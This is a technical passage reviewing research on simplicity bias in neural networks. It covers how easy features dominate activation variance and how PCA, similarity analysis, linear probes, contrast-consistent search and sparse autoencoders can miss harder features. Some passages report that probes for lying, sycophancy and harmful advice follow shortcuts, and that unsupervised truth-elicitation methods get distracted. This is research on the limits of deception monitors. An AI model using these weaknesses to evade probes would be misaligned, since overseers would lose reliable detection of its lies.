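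A rough version of the cost explanation extends the argument about size. Suppose that giving a feature the amplitude $h$ in the hidden layer takes incoming weights whose squares add up to $\kappa h^2$, where $\kappa$ is larger for harder features. The outgoing weight has to be $1/h$. The total $\kappa h^2 + 1/h^2$ is smallest when

$$h^2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

A feature that needs a squared weight norm 100 times as large to compute at the same scale would then get a tenth as much variance, because the network with the smallest total squared norm keeps that feature's signal small and amplifies it at the end. This calculation assumes that there is one layer of incoming weights and that features don't share weights. It also implies that the order in which the network learns the features shouldn't affect their variance.

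### An easy bit and a four-bit parity

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) measured the gap most cleanly. They trained small networks on lists of 32 random bits (64 according to the paper's appendix). The easy feature was the value of a single bit, the hard feature was the parity of four other bits, and the remaining bits were noise. The networks had a separate output for each feature.

The networks had four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and were trained on 4,096 examples. They learned the easy feature almost at once and the parity much later. By the end of training, they predicted both features perfectly on new examples.

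The easy feature still accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the parity feature for around 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). The unconstrained feature model predicts that the two features have equal shares and together account for all the variance, but here more than a third belonged to neither.

The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it. It grew especially fast while accuracy on the parity, the hard feature, was improving fastest, so learning the hard feature increased the easy feature's lead in variance. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as a cooperative pressure.

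In one network, they measured each of the 64 units in the last hidden layer. The units whose activations varied most with the parity at the end were those that had varied most with the easy feature at the start. As these units learned the parity, their response to the easy feature grew too. Only a few units became somewhat more selective for the parity's bits, and these had carried at least as much information about the bits as about the easy feature from the beginning.

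One possible reason is that a network strengthens the weak parity signal by increasing weights that also carry the easy feature. Signals from the noise bits also grew in many of the units, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

Features interacted in a similar way when the networks had to output four features of varying difficulty. Adding easy features to the task reduced the variance explained by harder ones, while adding hard features increased the variance explained by easier ones.

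### Learning order and intermediate results

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the easy feature dominates simply because the network learns it first. They trained networks on one feature until they had mastered it, then added the other. Starting with the easy feature changed little, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the parity feature narrowed the gap, but once the network began to learn the easy feature, that feature soon overtook the parity feature.

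The other cause they considered is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways. To find the XOR of two bits $x$ and $y$, one network could compute "$x$ or $y$" and "$x$ and $y$", then subtract the second from the first. Another could compute "$x$ but not $y$" and "$y$ but not $x$", then add them. Only the first network's hidden units distinguish two zeros from two ones, and only the second's distinguish the two cases in which XOR is 1. In both networks, the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in the two hidden units.

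Parities of more bits can be far more diluted. Suppose a layer counts how many of four bits are on, using four ReLU units that output $\max(0, n-k)$ for $k = 0, 1, 2, 3$, where $n$ is the count. A weighted sum gives the parity exactly:

$$\text{parity} = h_0 - 2h_1 + 2h_2 - 2h_3.$$

With random bits, however, the parity explains only about 1% of the variance in these units. Nearly all the rest reflects the count, which the network needs only as an intermediate result. The network needs no intermediate results to represent the value of a single bit.

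To include them in the measurement, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the value of the hard feature in the regression with a separate indicator for each pattern of the bits it depends on. Four bits have 16 patterns, and any quantity that depends on those bits alone is a weighted sum of the 16 indicators. In the counting example, the indicators would explain all the variance. The researchers ran this analysis for several hard features, from a simple "and" of some bits to more complicated rules:

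| Training | Variance explained by the hard feature's value | Variance explained by all patterns of its bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Far below the easy feature | Still well below the easy feature |
| Hard feature first | Closer to the easy feature, but below it | About equal to the easy feature, and slightly above it in some cases |

The two changes remove the gap only when combined. Computational difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the features are equally hard to compute in either order and the trained networks produce the same outputs, yet the variance shares differ. The result fits better with Braun and colleagues' finding that many hidden representations can support the same function, in which case training history could affect which one a network ends up with.

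The pattern analysis also shows that some of the variance the parity's value doesn't explain comes from computing the parity, so the hard computation takes up more of the layer's variance than the 5% figure suggests. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the word "bias" is open to question, since the representations differ partly because the computations do. Finding the parity itself is still a practical problem, because its direction carries little variance and the surrounding variance follows other quantities.

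A hard feature's representation may also depend on how the network found it. Singh and colleagues theorize that a network needs far more varied hidden units to discover a sparse parity than to represent it afterwards. If some of those units stay active after discovery, they would add variance unrelated to the parity's value. The theory does not predict how much variance they would add, and nobody has linked it directly to the measured gap.

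In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks had a larger gap in variance between the simple and complex features, while layer width made little difference. Smaller starting weights widened the gap somewhat, as expected if learning order matters, because the linear theory predicts that small weights separate the stages of learning more clearly.

### Frequency and the number of possible values

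A feature's share of the variance depends on how common it is as well as how simple it is. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report two easy features and two hard ones. One feature of each kind was present in half the examples and the other in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common features of the same difficulty.

Their explanation is that a common feature effectively receives more updates, so the network learns it earlier. The unconstrained feature model suggests another. A yes-or-no target has a standard deviation of 0.5 if it is present half the time and 0.3 if it is present 10% of the time. With weak penalties, the rare feature should therefore get about 60% as much hidden variance as the common one, even if training order plays no role. (The model uses squared error and these networks used cross-entropy, so only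 the direction of the effect is comparable.)

Features that can take more values also take up more of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer several questions about simple English sentences. Near the output, the identity of a noun explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. A sentence's emotional tone (positive, neutral or negative) explained more than its tense (past or present).

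The unconstrained model also predicts more variance for features with more values, because each value needs its own output. For $K$ equally common values and weak penalties, the total hidden variance is proportional to $(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, so a feature with ten values would have about four times as much variance as a feature with two. Identifying a noun isn't obviously simpler than saying whether it is plural, so someone who compares the two without accounting for the number of values could mistake this effect for simplicity bias.

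### Transformers

The transformers in these experiments had an encoder that processed the input and a decoder that output the features one after another. In the simplest task, the input was a string of 40 letters and the network had to output eight features, each based on a different stretch of the string. The simplest features indicated whether up to four letters exactly matched a target. Harder ones indicated whether all but one matched, or whether the number of matches was odd.

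In the last layer of the decoder, simpler features generally explained more variance. Each feature was measured at the step where the network was about to report it, so simple features can have this advantage even when they don't compete with other features for space in a single activation vector.

Features that the decoder reported earlier also tended to explain more variance than those it reported later. The order was random in each of the 128 datasets, so difficulty does not explain this effect. The effect was almost absent in the encoder.

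Another task used strings of nested brackets. The easiest question was which type of bracket came first, and harder ones concerned the structure of the string, such as its greatest depth. In the decoder's last layer, the type of the first bracket explained the most variance. In the encoder's last layer, the order was nearly reversed, and depth explained the most. The encoder also favoured sentence structure in the English task and features that involved more letters in the letter task. Whether simple features dominate a transformer can therefore depend on the layer.

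Some networks did not learn every bracket feature perfectly, so Lampinen and colleagues could check whether better-learned features explain more variance. Across 32 training runs, they found no clear relationship between a feature's accuracy and its share of the variance, although accuracy didn't vary much between runs.

Simplicity bias may differ in strength between transformers and fully connected networks. Paren found that transformers performed better with noisy labels but worse on long parities. Those experiments measured only accuracy, and the two kinds of network also differed in size and training settings.

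### When harder features dominate

The pattern can reverse in image classifiers. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, each with ten possible values. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. Colour explained the most variance in convolutional networks without residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. In a ResNet-18, which has these connections, colour dominated only briefly before shape overtook it.

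This result shows that the feature a network learns first does not always end up with the most variance. The researchers suggest that residual connections may favour features that combine information from a large area, which would also fit the results from the transformers' encoders. But adding residual connections to the fully connected networks did not change which feature dominated.

The ResNet favoured colour and texture over shape when each image contained two extra objects that were irrelevant to the task and every feature had only two possible values. Reducing the number of values without adding objects had only weakened the preference for shape, so the extra objects were probably the main reason for the reversal. In a further task, the networks also had to classify whether two objects had the same colour, texture or shape. In both architectures, the properties of single objects took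 up more variance than these comparisons, although the differences had mostly disappeared by the last hidden layer.

The choice of optimiser can also reverse the gap in fully connected networks, but only with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Without dropout, every optimiser that Lampinen and colleagues tried produced a large gap in favour of the easy feature. With a moderate amount of dropout, the hard feature took up slightly more of the variance in networks trained with Adam, while the easy feature still took up more in those trained with SGD.

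The reversal happened only at the very end of training. The easy feature still dominated under every optimiser when accuracy on the hard feature had reached 90–95%. Transformers trained with dropout on the letter task kept their usual biases even after they had fully learned the task. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect large models, which rarely train to full convergence, to resemble models at the earlier stages.

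They don't explain why dropout has this effect, but the analysis by Braun and colleagues suggests one possibility. In their linear networks, noise in the weights favours solutions with small hidden activations and small outgoing weights, the same two quantities that the unconstrained feature model penalises. If dropout acts like such noise, long training could move a network towards equal variance for equally important outputs. That would explain why the gap shrinks, but not why the hard feature moves ahead.

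### Features of natural images

All these measurements come from small networks and artificial tasks, where the researchers knew every feature in advance. Fel and colleagues instead used a decomposition method to find the 10,000 directions that they scored for complexity in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then asked when each feature appeared and how much it influenced the network's answers.

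To find out when each feature appeared, they measured how well a linear probe could read it from the next-to-last layer after each of the 90 epochs (passes through the training data). Complex features generally became readable later. The correlation between a feature's complexity and the time it took to appear was close to 0.5, which is substantial but leaves many exceptions.

They measured importance as the average size of a feature's contribution to the network's score for a class. If $z$ is the feature's value and $y$ the score, the importance is

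$$\Gamma(z) = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}\,z\right|.$$

After the first epoch, the features that contributed most to this network's decisions were no simpler than the others. By epoch 90, importance and simplicity were clearly related, and the features that contributed most were generally simple. So the network's preference for using simple features developed during training, even though those features were the first to appear.

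Average complexity across all features rose quickly during training and then levelled off, but it fell among the most important 1%. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, because the network seems to move the computation of important features into earlier layers. However, they extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so the decline doesn't show that any particular feature became simpler. Their complexity score also assumes that every layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, which they note is clearly untrue early in training.

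Residual connections may help simple features reach the end of the network. For the 100 simplest features, the residual connections already carried nearly all the relevant information after the third block of layers. The network built the 100 most complex features gradually, using both the residual connections and the layers they skip.

These results are broadly compatible with the variance gap, but they measure a feature's contribution to a score, which depends on both its size in the activations and the weight that the last layer gives it. A low-variance feature can contribute as much as a high-variance one if its weight is larger. This must be true of the parity in the networks that predict both features with equal confidence. Fel and colleagues also chose their 10,000 directions by how well they reconstructed the activations, so their method may have missed complex features with very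 little variance.

### Shortcuts that compete for one label

If the features compete to predict one label, the shortcut can hold back learning of the intended feature before the model fully represents it. The effect of learning order should then be at least as strong as it is without competition, and intermediate results will still dilute the variance of a complicated feature. The ratio of 50% to 5% doesn't apply here, because with a near-perfect shortcut the intended feature's share of the variance could be close to zero.

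A single output also changes the theoretical baseline. In the unconstrained feature model, the last hidden layer then needs only one direction, and each training example's position along it depends only on its label. Suppose a classifier's output is $3c + 1.58b$, where $c$ is the bird and $b$ the background, and the last hidden layer contains only this combination. On images where the two vary independently, the bird would explain 78% of the variance and the background 22%. Each feature's share of the variance would then directly reflect how much the network relies on that feature, unlike when the outputs are separate.

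Real classifiers don't reach this extreme on new images. If they did, training a new last layer could not help, because it would receive only one number per image. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained large improvements on Waterbirds this way, which shows that the hidden layer had kept information about the bird separate from the background.

The best direct evidence on competing features comes from language models. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages with the same names and dates but different sentence templates. The person and the type of fact fully determined the answer. But some answers were more common in one language than in the other, so the language was also a weak clue, just as a Spanish text is more likely to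 mention a Spanish city.

The models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language in which they had learned them, but between 40% and 100% in the other language, depending on the training data. Models that did badly in the other language went through an early phase in which sentences in the same language had similar activations even if they expressed different facts. To measure this separation by language, Blum and colleagues took the average similarity between activations for the same fact in the two languages and divided it by the similarity within one language. Across training runs, this score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Some of that correlation probably reflects the share of facts that appeared in both languages, which varied between runs and affected both the score and the accuracy.

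More informative experiments varied how well the language predicted the answer or how easy it was to recognise. Blum and colleagues added the same new facts to two copies of a dataset. In one copy, they assigned the facts to languages so that the mix of answers was more similar across languages, and in the other so that it differed more. Accuracy across languages was consistently lower with the second copy, where the language predicted the answer better. In another comparison, the models read text one character at a time. Putting one language's templates in capitals and the other's in lower case made the language easy to recognise. The activations then separated more, and accuracy across languages fell.

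The language feature also remained in the activations after the model had learned the facts and no longer needed the clue. Blum and colleagues measured similarity rather than variance explained, and their models had to recall facts rather than recognise objects. Their results still support the idea that a feature can take up a large share of the activations because it is easy and useful early in training, and keep that share after a better feature becomes available.

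A variance gap can also lead a later model to rely more on the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues took networks that had already learned both the easy and the hard feature through separate outputs, and trained new classifiers on their hidden activations. The classifiers' target label agreed with each feature equally often. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became stronger predictors, the classifiers' reliance shifted toward the easy one.

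The original network already computed the hard feature, so the new classifier didn't have to learn it from the raw input, but the hard feature's lower variance was still a disadvantage. In the toy layer $3s\,u + 1c\,v$, $s$ is the background and $c$ is the bird. If the two are equally predictive, the first training step of a linear classifier that starts at zero gives the background three times as much weight as the bird. The background is also three times as large in the activations, so its effect on the output is nine times as large.

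## What PCA, similarity measures and linear probes recover

A researcher can miss a direction in a layer even if it identifies the bird perfectly. The risk depends on the method and the inputs. We can work out both effects by hand in the toy layer $3s\,u + 1c\,v$, where $s$ is the background and $c$ is the bird.

### Two features in two dimensions

Suppose the researcher records activations on inputs where background and bird agree 95% of the time, which again gives a correlation of 0.9. In the coordinates $u$ and $v$, the activations have the covariance matrix

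$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 2.7\\ 2.7 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are the variances along $u$ and $v$, and 2.7 is $3\times1\times0.9$. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them:

$$\lambda = 5 \pm \sqrt{23.29} = 9.83 \ \text{ and } \ 0.17.$$

The first component therefore explains 98% of the variance. It points along $0.96u + 0.29v$, about 17 degrees from the background direction towards the bird direction.

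Despite the tilt, this component is of little use for finding the bird. Its sign matches the background on every input, so it matches the bird only when the two agree. The second component, $-0.29u + 0.96v$, is about ±0.08 on the 95% of inputs where bird and background match, and about ±1.83 on the rest. A plot would show most inputs bunched near zero with a few outliers, so a researcher could easily mistake the component for a detector of unusual images. Its sign matches the bird on every input, but a small amount of noise would obscure the sign where the value is only ±0.08.

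Small amplitude and correlation cause separate problems, which are easier to see one at a time:

| Toy layer | First component | Share of variance | Second component | Variance along the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitudes 3 and 1, no correlation | Background | 90% | Bird | 1 |
| Equal amplitudes of 1, correlation 0.9 | Equal mixture of both | 95% | Difference between them | 0.1 |
| Amplitudes 3 and 1, correlation 0.9 | Mostly background | 98% | Mostly bird, minus some background | 0.17 |

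A small amplitude ranks the bird feature lower among the principal components but doesn't change its direction, so keeping more components is enough to recover it. When features are correlated, PCA mixes their directions, and keeping more components doesn't separate them. To separate them, the researcher needs inputs on which the features vary independently, though the bird feature will still have the smaller amplitude.

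The problems also compound in a real layer, which has hundreds of dimensions. Any unrelated property with a variance above 0.17 would push the second component down the list. With balanced inputs, only properties with a variance above 1 would come before the bird.

### Keeping only the top components

The easy bit and the four-bit parity were statistically independent in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, so they could test the effect of amplitude on its own. They kept only the top few principal components of a trained network's last hidden layer and computed its outputs from those. With two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the parity stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

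The toy layer would need only two components. The trained networks needed more, partly because the easy feature spread over the first two components when one could have represented it. In the plots of networks with one easy feature, the parity appeared along the third component. Each additional easy feature moved the parity one component later, so with four easy features it appeared along the sixth.

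A t-SNE map, which places similar activations close together in two dimensions, showed the parity more clearly than the top principal components did when there were few easy features. With four easy features, the parity clusters would have been hard to recognise without labels.

These networks are tiny, and a large model computes far more than five features. The pattern suggests that a complicated feature in a large model could lie hundreds of principal components down, but these experiments are not enough to infer its actual position.

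Truncation can also cause errors that ordinary test data doesn't reveal. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues found that a transformer could stay accurate on ordinary test data but fail on harder data after they reduced some of its internal vectors to their top components. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the harder data may depend on complicated features with little variance. In the toy layer, a bird classifier given only the first component would still be right on 95% of inputs like those in the training data.

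### A small direction that controls the output

A feature with low variance can still matter to the network. Lampinen and colleagues reversed the network's answers about the parity by shifting activations along the parity's difference vector.

That shift was also smaller than the one needed to reverse the answers about the easy feature. In the toy layer, changing the bird moves the activations by 2, and changing the background moves them by 6. Low-variance features may therefore be more fragile, because a disturbance of a given size is larger relative to their normal range. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it.

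Interventions are good for checking a candidate direction, but the candidate has to be found some other way. In this experiment, the researchers knew the parity of every input, so they could calculate the parity vector directly. Someone who chooses directions from the top principal components will mostly test simple features, and every test may succeed. A strong intervention can also override other features that normally contribute to the same answer, making the tested feature look like the only cause.

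### Why similar networks can look different

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks, or a network and a brain, without matching their individual units. Researchers show both systems the same inputs. For each system, they calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. The similarity score is the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Those distances depend heavily on amplitude. In the toy layer, the squared distance between two inputs is 36 if only the background differs and 4 if only the bird differs. If the two features vary independently, the layer's squared distances correlate at 0.99 with those of a network that represents only the background, and at 0.11 with those of one that represents only the bird. By this measure, a network that computes both features is almost the same as one that cannot recognise birds.

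In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues compared networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature with networks that computed only one of them. The networks that computed both looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones.

Amplitude doesn't explain everything, because the hard-only networks' representations were not particularly similar to each other either, even though the networks had all learned the same function. When the researchers trained networks on pairs of features, two networks that computed the same pair of hard features could have less similar representations than either did with a network that computed easy features from the same inputs. This is probably because networks can compute a nonlinear feature through different intermediate results. Cosine distance, which depends on the angle between activations rather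 than their size, gave much the same results.

Neuroscientists often judge a model by how well it predicts one person's brain activity. They treat the accuracy of predictions made from other people's brain activity as a ceiling. But in these experiments, the easy-feature networks could not do the hard tasks, yet they matched the hard-feature networks better than the hard-feature networks matched each other. A model could therefore reach the ceiling and still leave out an important part of the computation. It is unclear how often this happens, since brains may not share the bias towards simple features.

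### What researchers tend to find

Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that produce strong signals and neglects others that matter just as much. The effect would be worse if the easiest features to detect were also the easiest to interpret. That seems plausible for a simple property such as colour, which a researcher can recognise at a glance.

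They don't conclude that analysing activations is useless. The easy feature in their networks does control one of the outputs, and the networks that share it look alike because they share part of their computation. But the bias casts doubt on claims that such an analysis has found everything.

Weighting every direction equally would not solve the problem, because many directions are noise. In the network with two yes-or-no outputs, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to the answers. The researchers recommend starting from behaviour instead. If the known features can't account for everything a network does, something must be missing. This works well for a network with two outputs and few enough possible inputs to list on a disk, but it's much harder for a language model.

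The article also gives the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate result looks like gibberish to anyone without the key. There is no known reason for trained networks to work this way, and the method is too slow for many practical uses. But it shows that a feature isn't necessarily easy to read just because a system computes with it.

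### When a labelled probe follows the shortcut

A linear probe doesn't rank directions by variance, so small amplitude is less of an obstacle. If the toy layer contains no noise, a least-squares probe for the bird gives all its weight to $v$ and none to $u$, even when bird and background agree 95% of the time.

Noise changes this. Suppose the activations also contain independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, and the researcher trains the probe on the correlated inputs:

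| Noise variance | Weight on $u$ | Weight on $v$ | Accuracy on inputs like the training data | Accuracy when bird and background disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 99.8% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 95% | 8% |

In the last row the two weights are equal, but the background is three times as large in the activations, so it affects the probe's output three times as much. An accuracy of 95% would probably persuade most researchers that they had found the bird feature. With the same noise, a probe trained on balanced inputs would put no weight on the background and would be right 84% of the time, whether or not the two features agreed.

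If the features agree on every training input, the labels can't distinguish them. A 2026 study of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, examined this case with 37 text features, including a passage's language, its use of capital letters, and whether it contained lies. In one example, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish Spanish text containing code from English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English text containing code to find out whether it had learned the language or the presence of code.

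They could build 663 such pairs of features. Training on both ways of matching up each pair gave 1,326 contests. For each contest, they trained linear probes on the model's activations and also fine-tuned all the model's weights. One kind of probe used activations averaged over the passage, and another used activations at the final position, where the model was about to answer.

A single number per feature, its "strength", predicted most of the results. The difference between two features' strengths predicts how much the classifier favors one over the other, measured as the log-odds of its answer. When the researchers left out each pair in turn and estimated the strengths from the rest, they correctly predicted which feature the classifier would favor for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning.

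For probes, a feature's strength closely followed the distance between the average activations for its two values. A short calculation explains why. Suppose the activations are

$$m + \tfrac12(x\,a + y\,b),$$

where the features $x$ and $y$ are each ±1, and $a$ and $b$ are the changes in activations that they produce. If $x=y$ in all the training data, the difference between the class averages is $a+b$, and a strongly regularised probe points roughly in that direction. On a test input with $x=1$ and $y=-1$, its score relative to the midpoint is

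$$(a+b)\cdot\tfrac12(a-b) = \tfrac12\left(\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2\right).$$

The probe therefore follows whichever feature changes the activations more. For a feature whose two values are equally common, $\|a\|^2/4$ is also the variance it contributes, so in this setting the probe has the same bias towards high variance as PCA. The calculation assumes that the effects of the two features add, which is only approximately true in a language model.

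Fine-tuning followed the activation differences much less closely. The rank correlation between a feature's strength in fine-tuning and its activation difference was 0.63 with activations averaged over the passage and 0.85 with activations from the final position. For example, a random string inserted once into a passage barely changed the average but could have a large effect on the fine-tuned model. Probe results are therefore a poor guide to which of two matching features a fine-tuned model will learn.

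Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest features, and stayed near the bottom for probes at every layer. Harmful advice was also weak overall, but it did better in some middle layers and when the researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model. Rewriting passages to make the losing feature as intense as possible, for instance by making every sentence false, changed the winner in only one of 663 probe contests.

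Naming the feature to classify in the prompt usually moved fine-tuning towards that feature but barely changed the passage-averaged probe. Adding training examples from one of the two missing combinations of features was more effective, producing the intended answer on the other missing combination in 69% of cases. Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying.

These rankings measure what a probe learns when lying always coincides with something else. A probe trained on balanced examples might still detect lies well. But real collections of lies could easily have such a coincidence, for example if all the lies came from one source with a distinctive style.

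The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. AI systems did most of the work under human direction, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers' main concern is the test passages, most of which were written by one language model and checked by another, with only spot checks by a person. The probe rankings were nearly identical in four other language models, but those tests can't rule out a flaw in the passages. When six features coincided instead of two, probes and fine-tuning agreed only in part.

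### Searching for truth without labels

Labels are hardest to get when a model might encode information that people don't have. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe that needs no labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS starts with a yes-or-no question and adds each answer in turn, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher records the activations for both versions and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from one group and the average of all the "No" activations from the other. Without this step, the most obvious difference between the versions would be the answer word itself. A linear probe then converts each activation vector to a probability that the answer is true, $p^+$ for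 "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises

$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2,$$

averaged over the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second when one of them is close to zero. The result is a direction that separates the answers into two groups, but the method can't tell which group is the true one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that this loss isn't specific to truth. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter q, setting $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ makes both terms zero. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also points out that every binary variable should show this kind of consistency. But the proof shows only that such solutions exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and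 training may not find them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Then they applied several unsupervised methods to activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. PCA, applied to the difference between the two versions of each prompt, separated the prompts by added word but did no better than chance at separating positive reviews from negative ones. CCS gave mixed results, with many of its 50 random starting points leading to a perfect detector of the added word.

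In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A supervised probe predicted the sentiment well throughout, so the activations still contained that information.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion as such. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was equally clear only when the prompt made Alice much more emphatic.

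CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict, even though PCA does not use logical consistency. Emmons had already noted that PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original CCS experiments. Most of their success therefore seems to come from comparing the two versions of each question, which removes a lot of irrelevant variation and often leaves truth as the largest difference.

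### How an irrelevant word survives the comparison

The added word, "Banana" or "Shed", matters even though both versions of a prompt end with the same word, which should cancel when one version is subtracted from the other. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by assuming that the model also represents combinations of features.

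Let $t=\pm1$ be the answer in the prompt and $w=\pm1$ the added word. If a direction encodes the product $tw$, its value is $w$ in the version with $t=1$ and $-w$ in the version with $t=-1$. The difference is $2w$, which identifies the added word. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove this difference, because $w$ averages to zero over the dataset.

They also connect the CCS loss to variance. If $X$ and $Y$ are the projections of the two normalised versions onto a direction, then

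$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

Large projections increase the first two terms and make a probe confident, while projections with opposite signs increase the last term and make the probe consistent. High-variance directions therefore tend to have a low CCS loss. However, a probe can also become confident along a low-variance direction by using a larger weight. Training from small weights will still usually reach the high-variance direction sooner.

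The explanation suggests a remedy. Averaging the activations of the two versions cancels $t$ and $tw$ but keeps $w$, so prompts with the same added word form a cluster. Within a cluster, $tw$ is a constant multiple of $t$, so subtracting the averages for each cluster removes both $t$ and $tw$. On the banana-and-shed task with Mistral-7B, this raised the average accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. A supervised probe reached 94%. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but PCA improved only from 68% to 69%.

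Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. With Mistral-7B, few CCS probes learned Alice's opinion, but most didn't learn the sentiment either. They also couldn't reproduce the result of an experiment in which Alice's opinion was only implied. In the original, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and almost half of the CCS probes matched those answers. In the three models Laurito and colleagues tried, the probes mostly gave the correct answers, so how easily a probe gets distracted evidently depends on the model.

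Their remedy of removing distracting words also leaves the more basic problem of identifying which set of beliefs, if any, is the model's own. A language model can represent what various people would say is true, and those beliefs are consistent under negation too. Both groups found that the accuracy of unsupervised probes could change when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally or introduced the answers as those of a careful professor.

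### Later tests of unsupervised probes

Researchers still use CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) applies a version of it to harmful and safe statements in 16 language models. As a control, it replaces the negation word with a meaningless marker. This made scores worse in some models, as it should if the probe depended on the meaning of the negation, but not in others. The method also needs more human input than the word "unsupervised" suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that someone has to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

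Newer methods that don't use activations have a similar weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that a language model finds mutually predictable. In a test on pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, the algorithm did no better than chance. The test was impossible by design, since nothing told the model about this preference, but it shows that such methods can recover only a concept that the model already associates with the task.

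*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison so far. The paper used Llama 3.1 8B to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, and added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions for each problem. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

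For each statement in a political collection, the model was asked either which way the statement leaned or whether it was factually correct. Whichever question was asked, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The exceptions were probes that combined the votes of 128 or 256 principal components. This fits the idea that information about truth lies in lower-ranked components and is missed by the top one. The same combinations did not work reliably on the other tasks.

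Even training a probe on labelled examples of an easier task, such as comparing the sizes of numbers, didn't reliably protect it from these distractions. Someone using such a probe on questions people can't answer would have no labels with which to detect the failure.

Canavan and colleagues attribute the pattern to salience, arguing that a character's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. But they infer each feature's salience from how much it distracted the probes, which makes the explanation partly circular. A stronger test would measure how much variance each feature contributes before training any probe, then check whether that predicts which feature the probe finds.

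## What sparse autoencoders recover

Like PCA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, but its directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the layer has dimensions. It could therefore learn separate directions for the background and the bird, but whether it does depends on its training objective.

### Which features are worth an entry

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of values $z$, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each value by the direction of the matching dictionary entry and adds up the results:

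$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The standard training objective, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write out, is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x-\hat x\|^2 + L\,\|z\|_1\right].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty of $L$ times the sum of the values, which keeps most of them at zero. The dictionary directions usually have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller.

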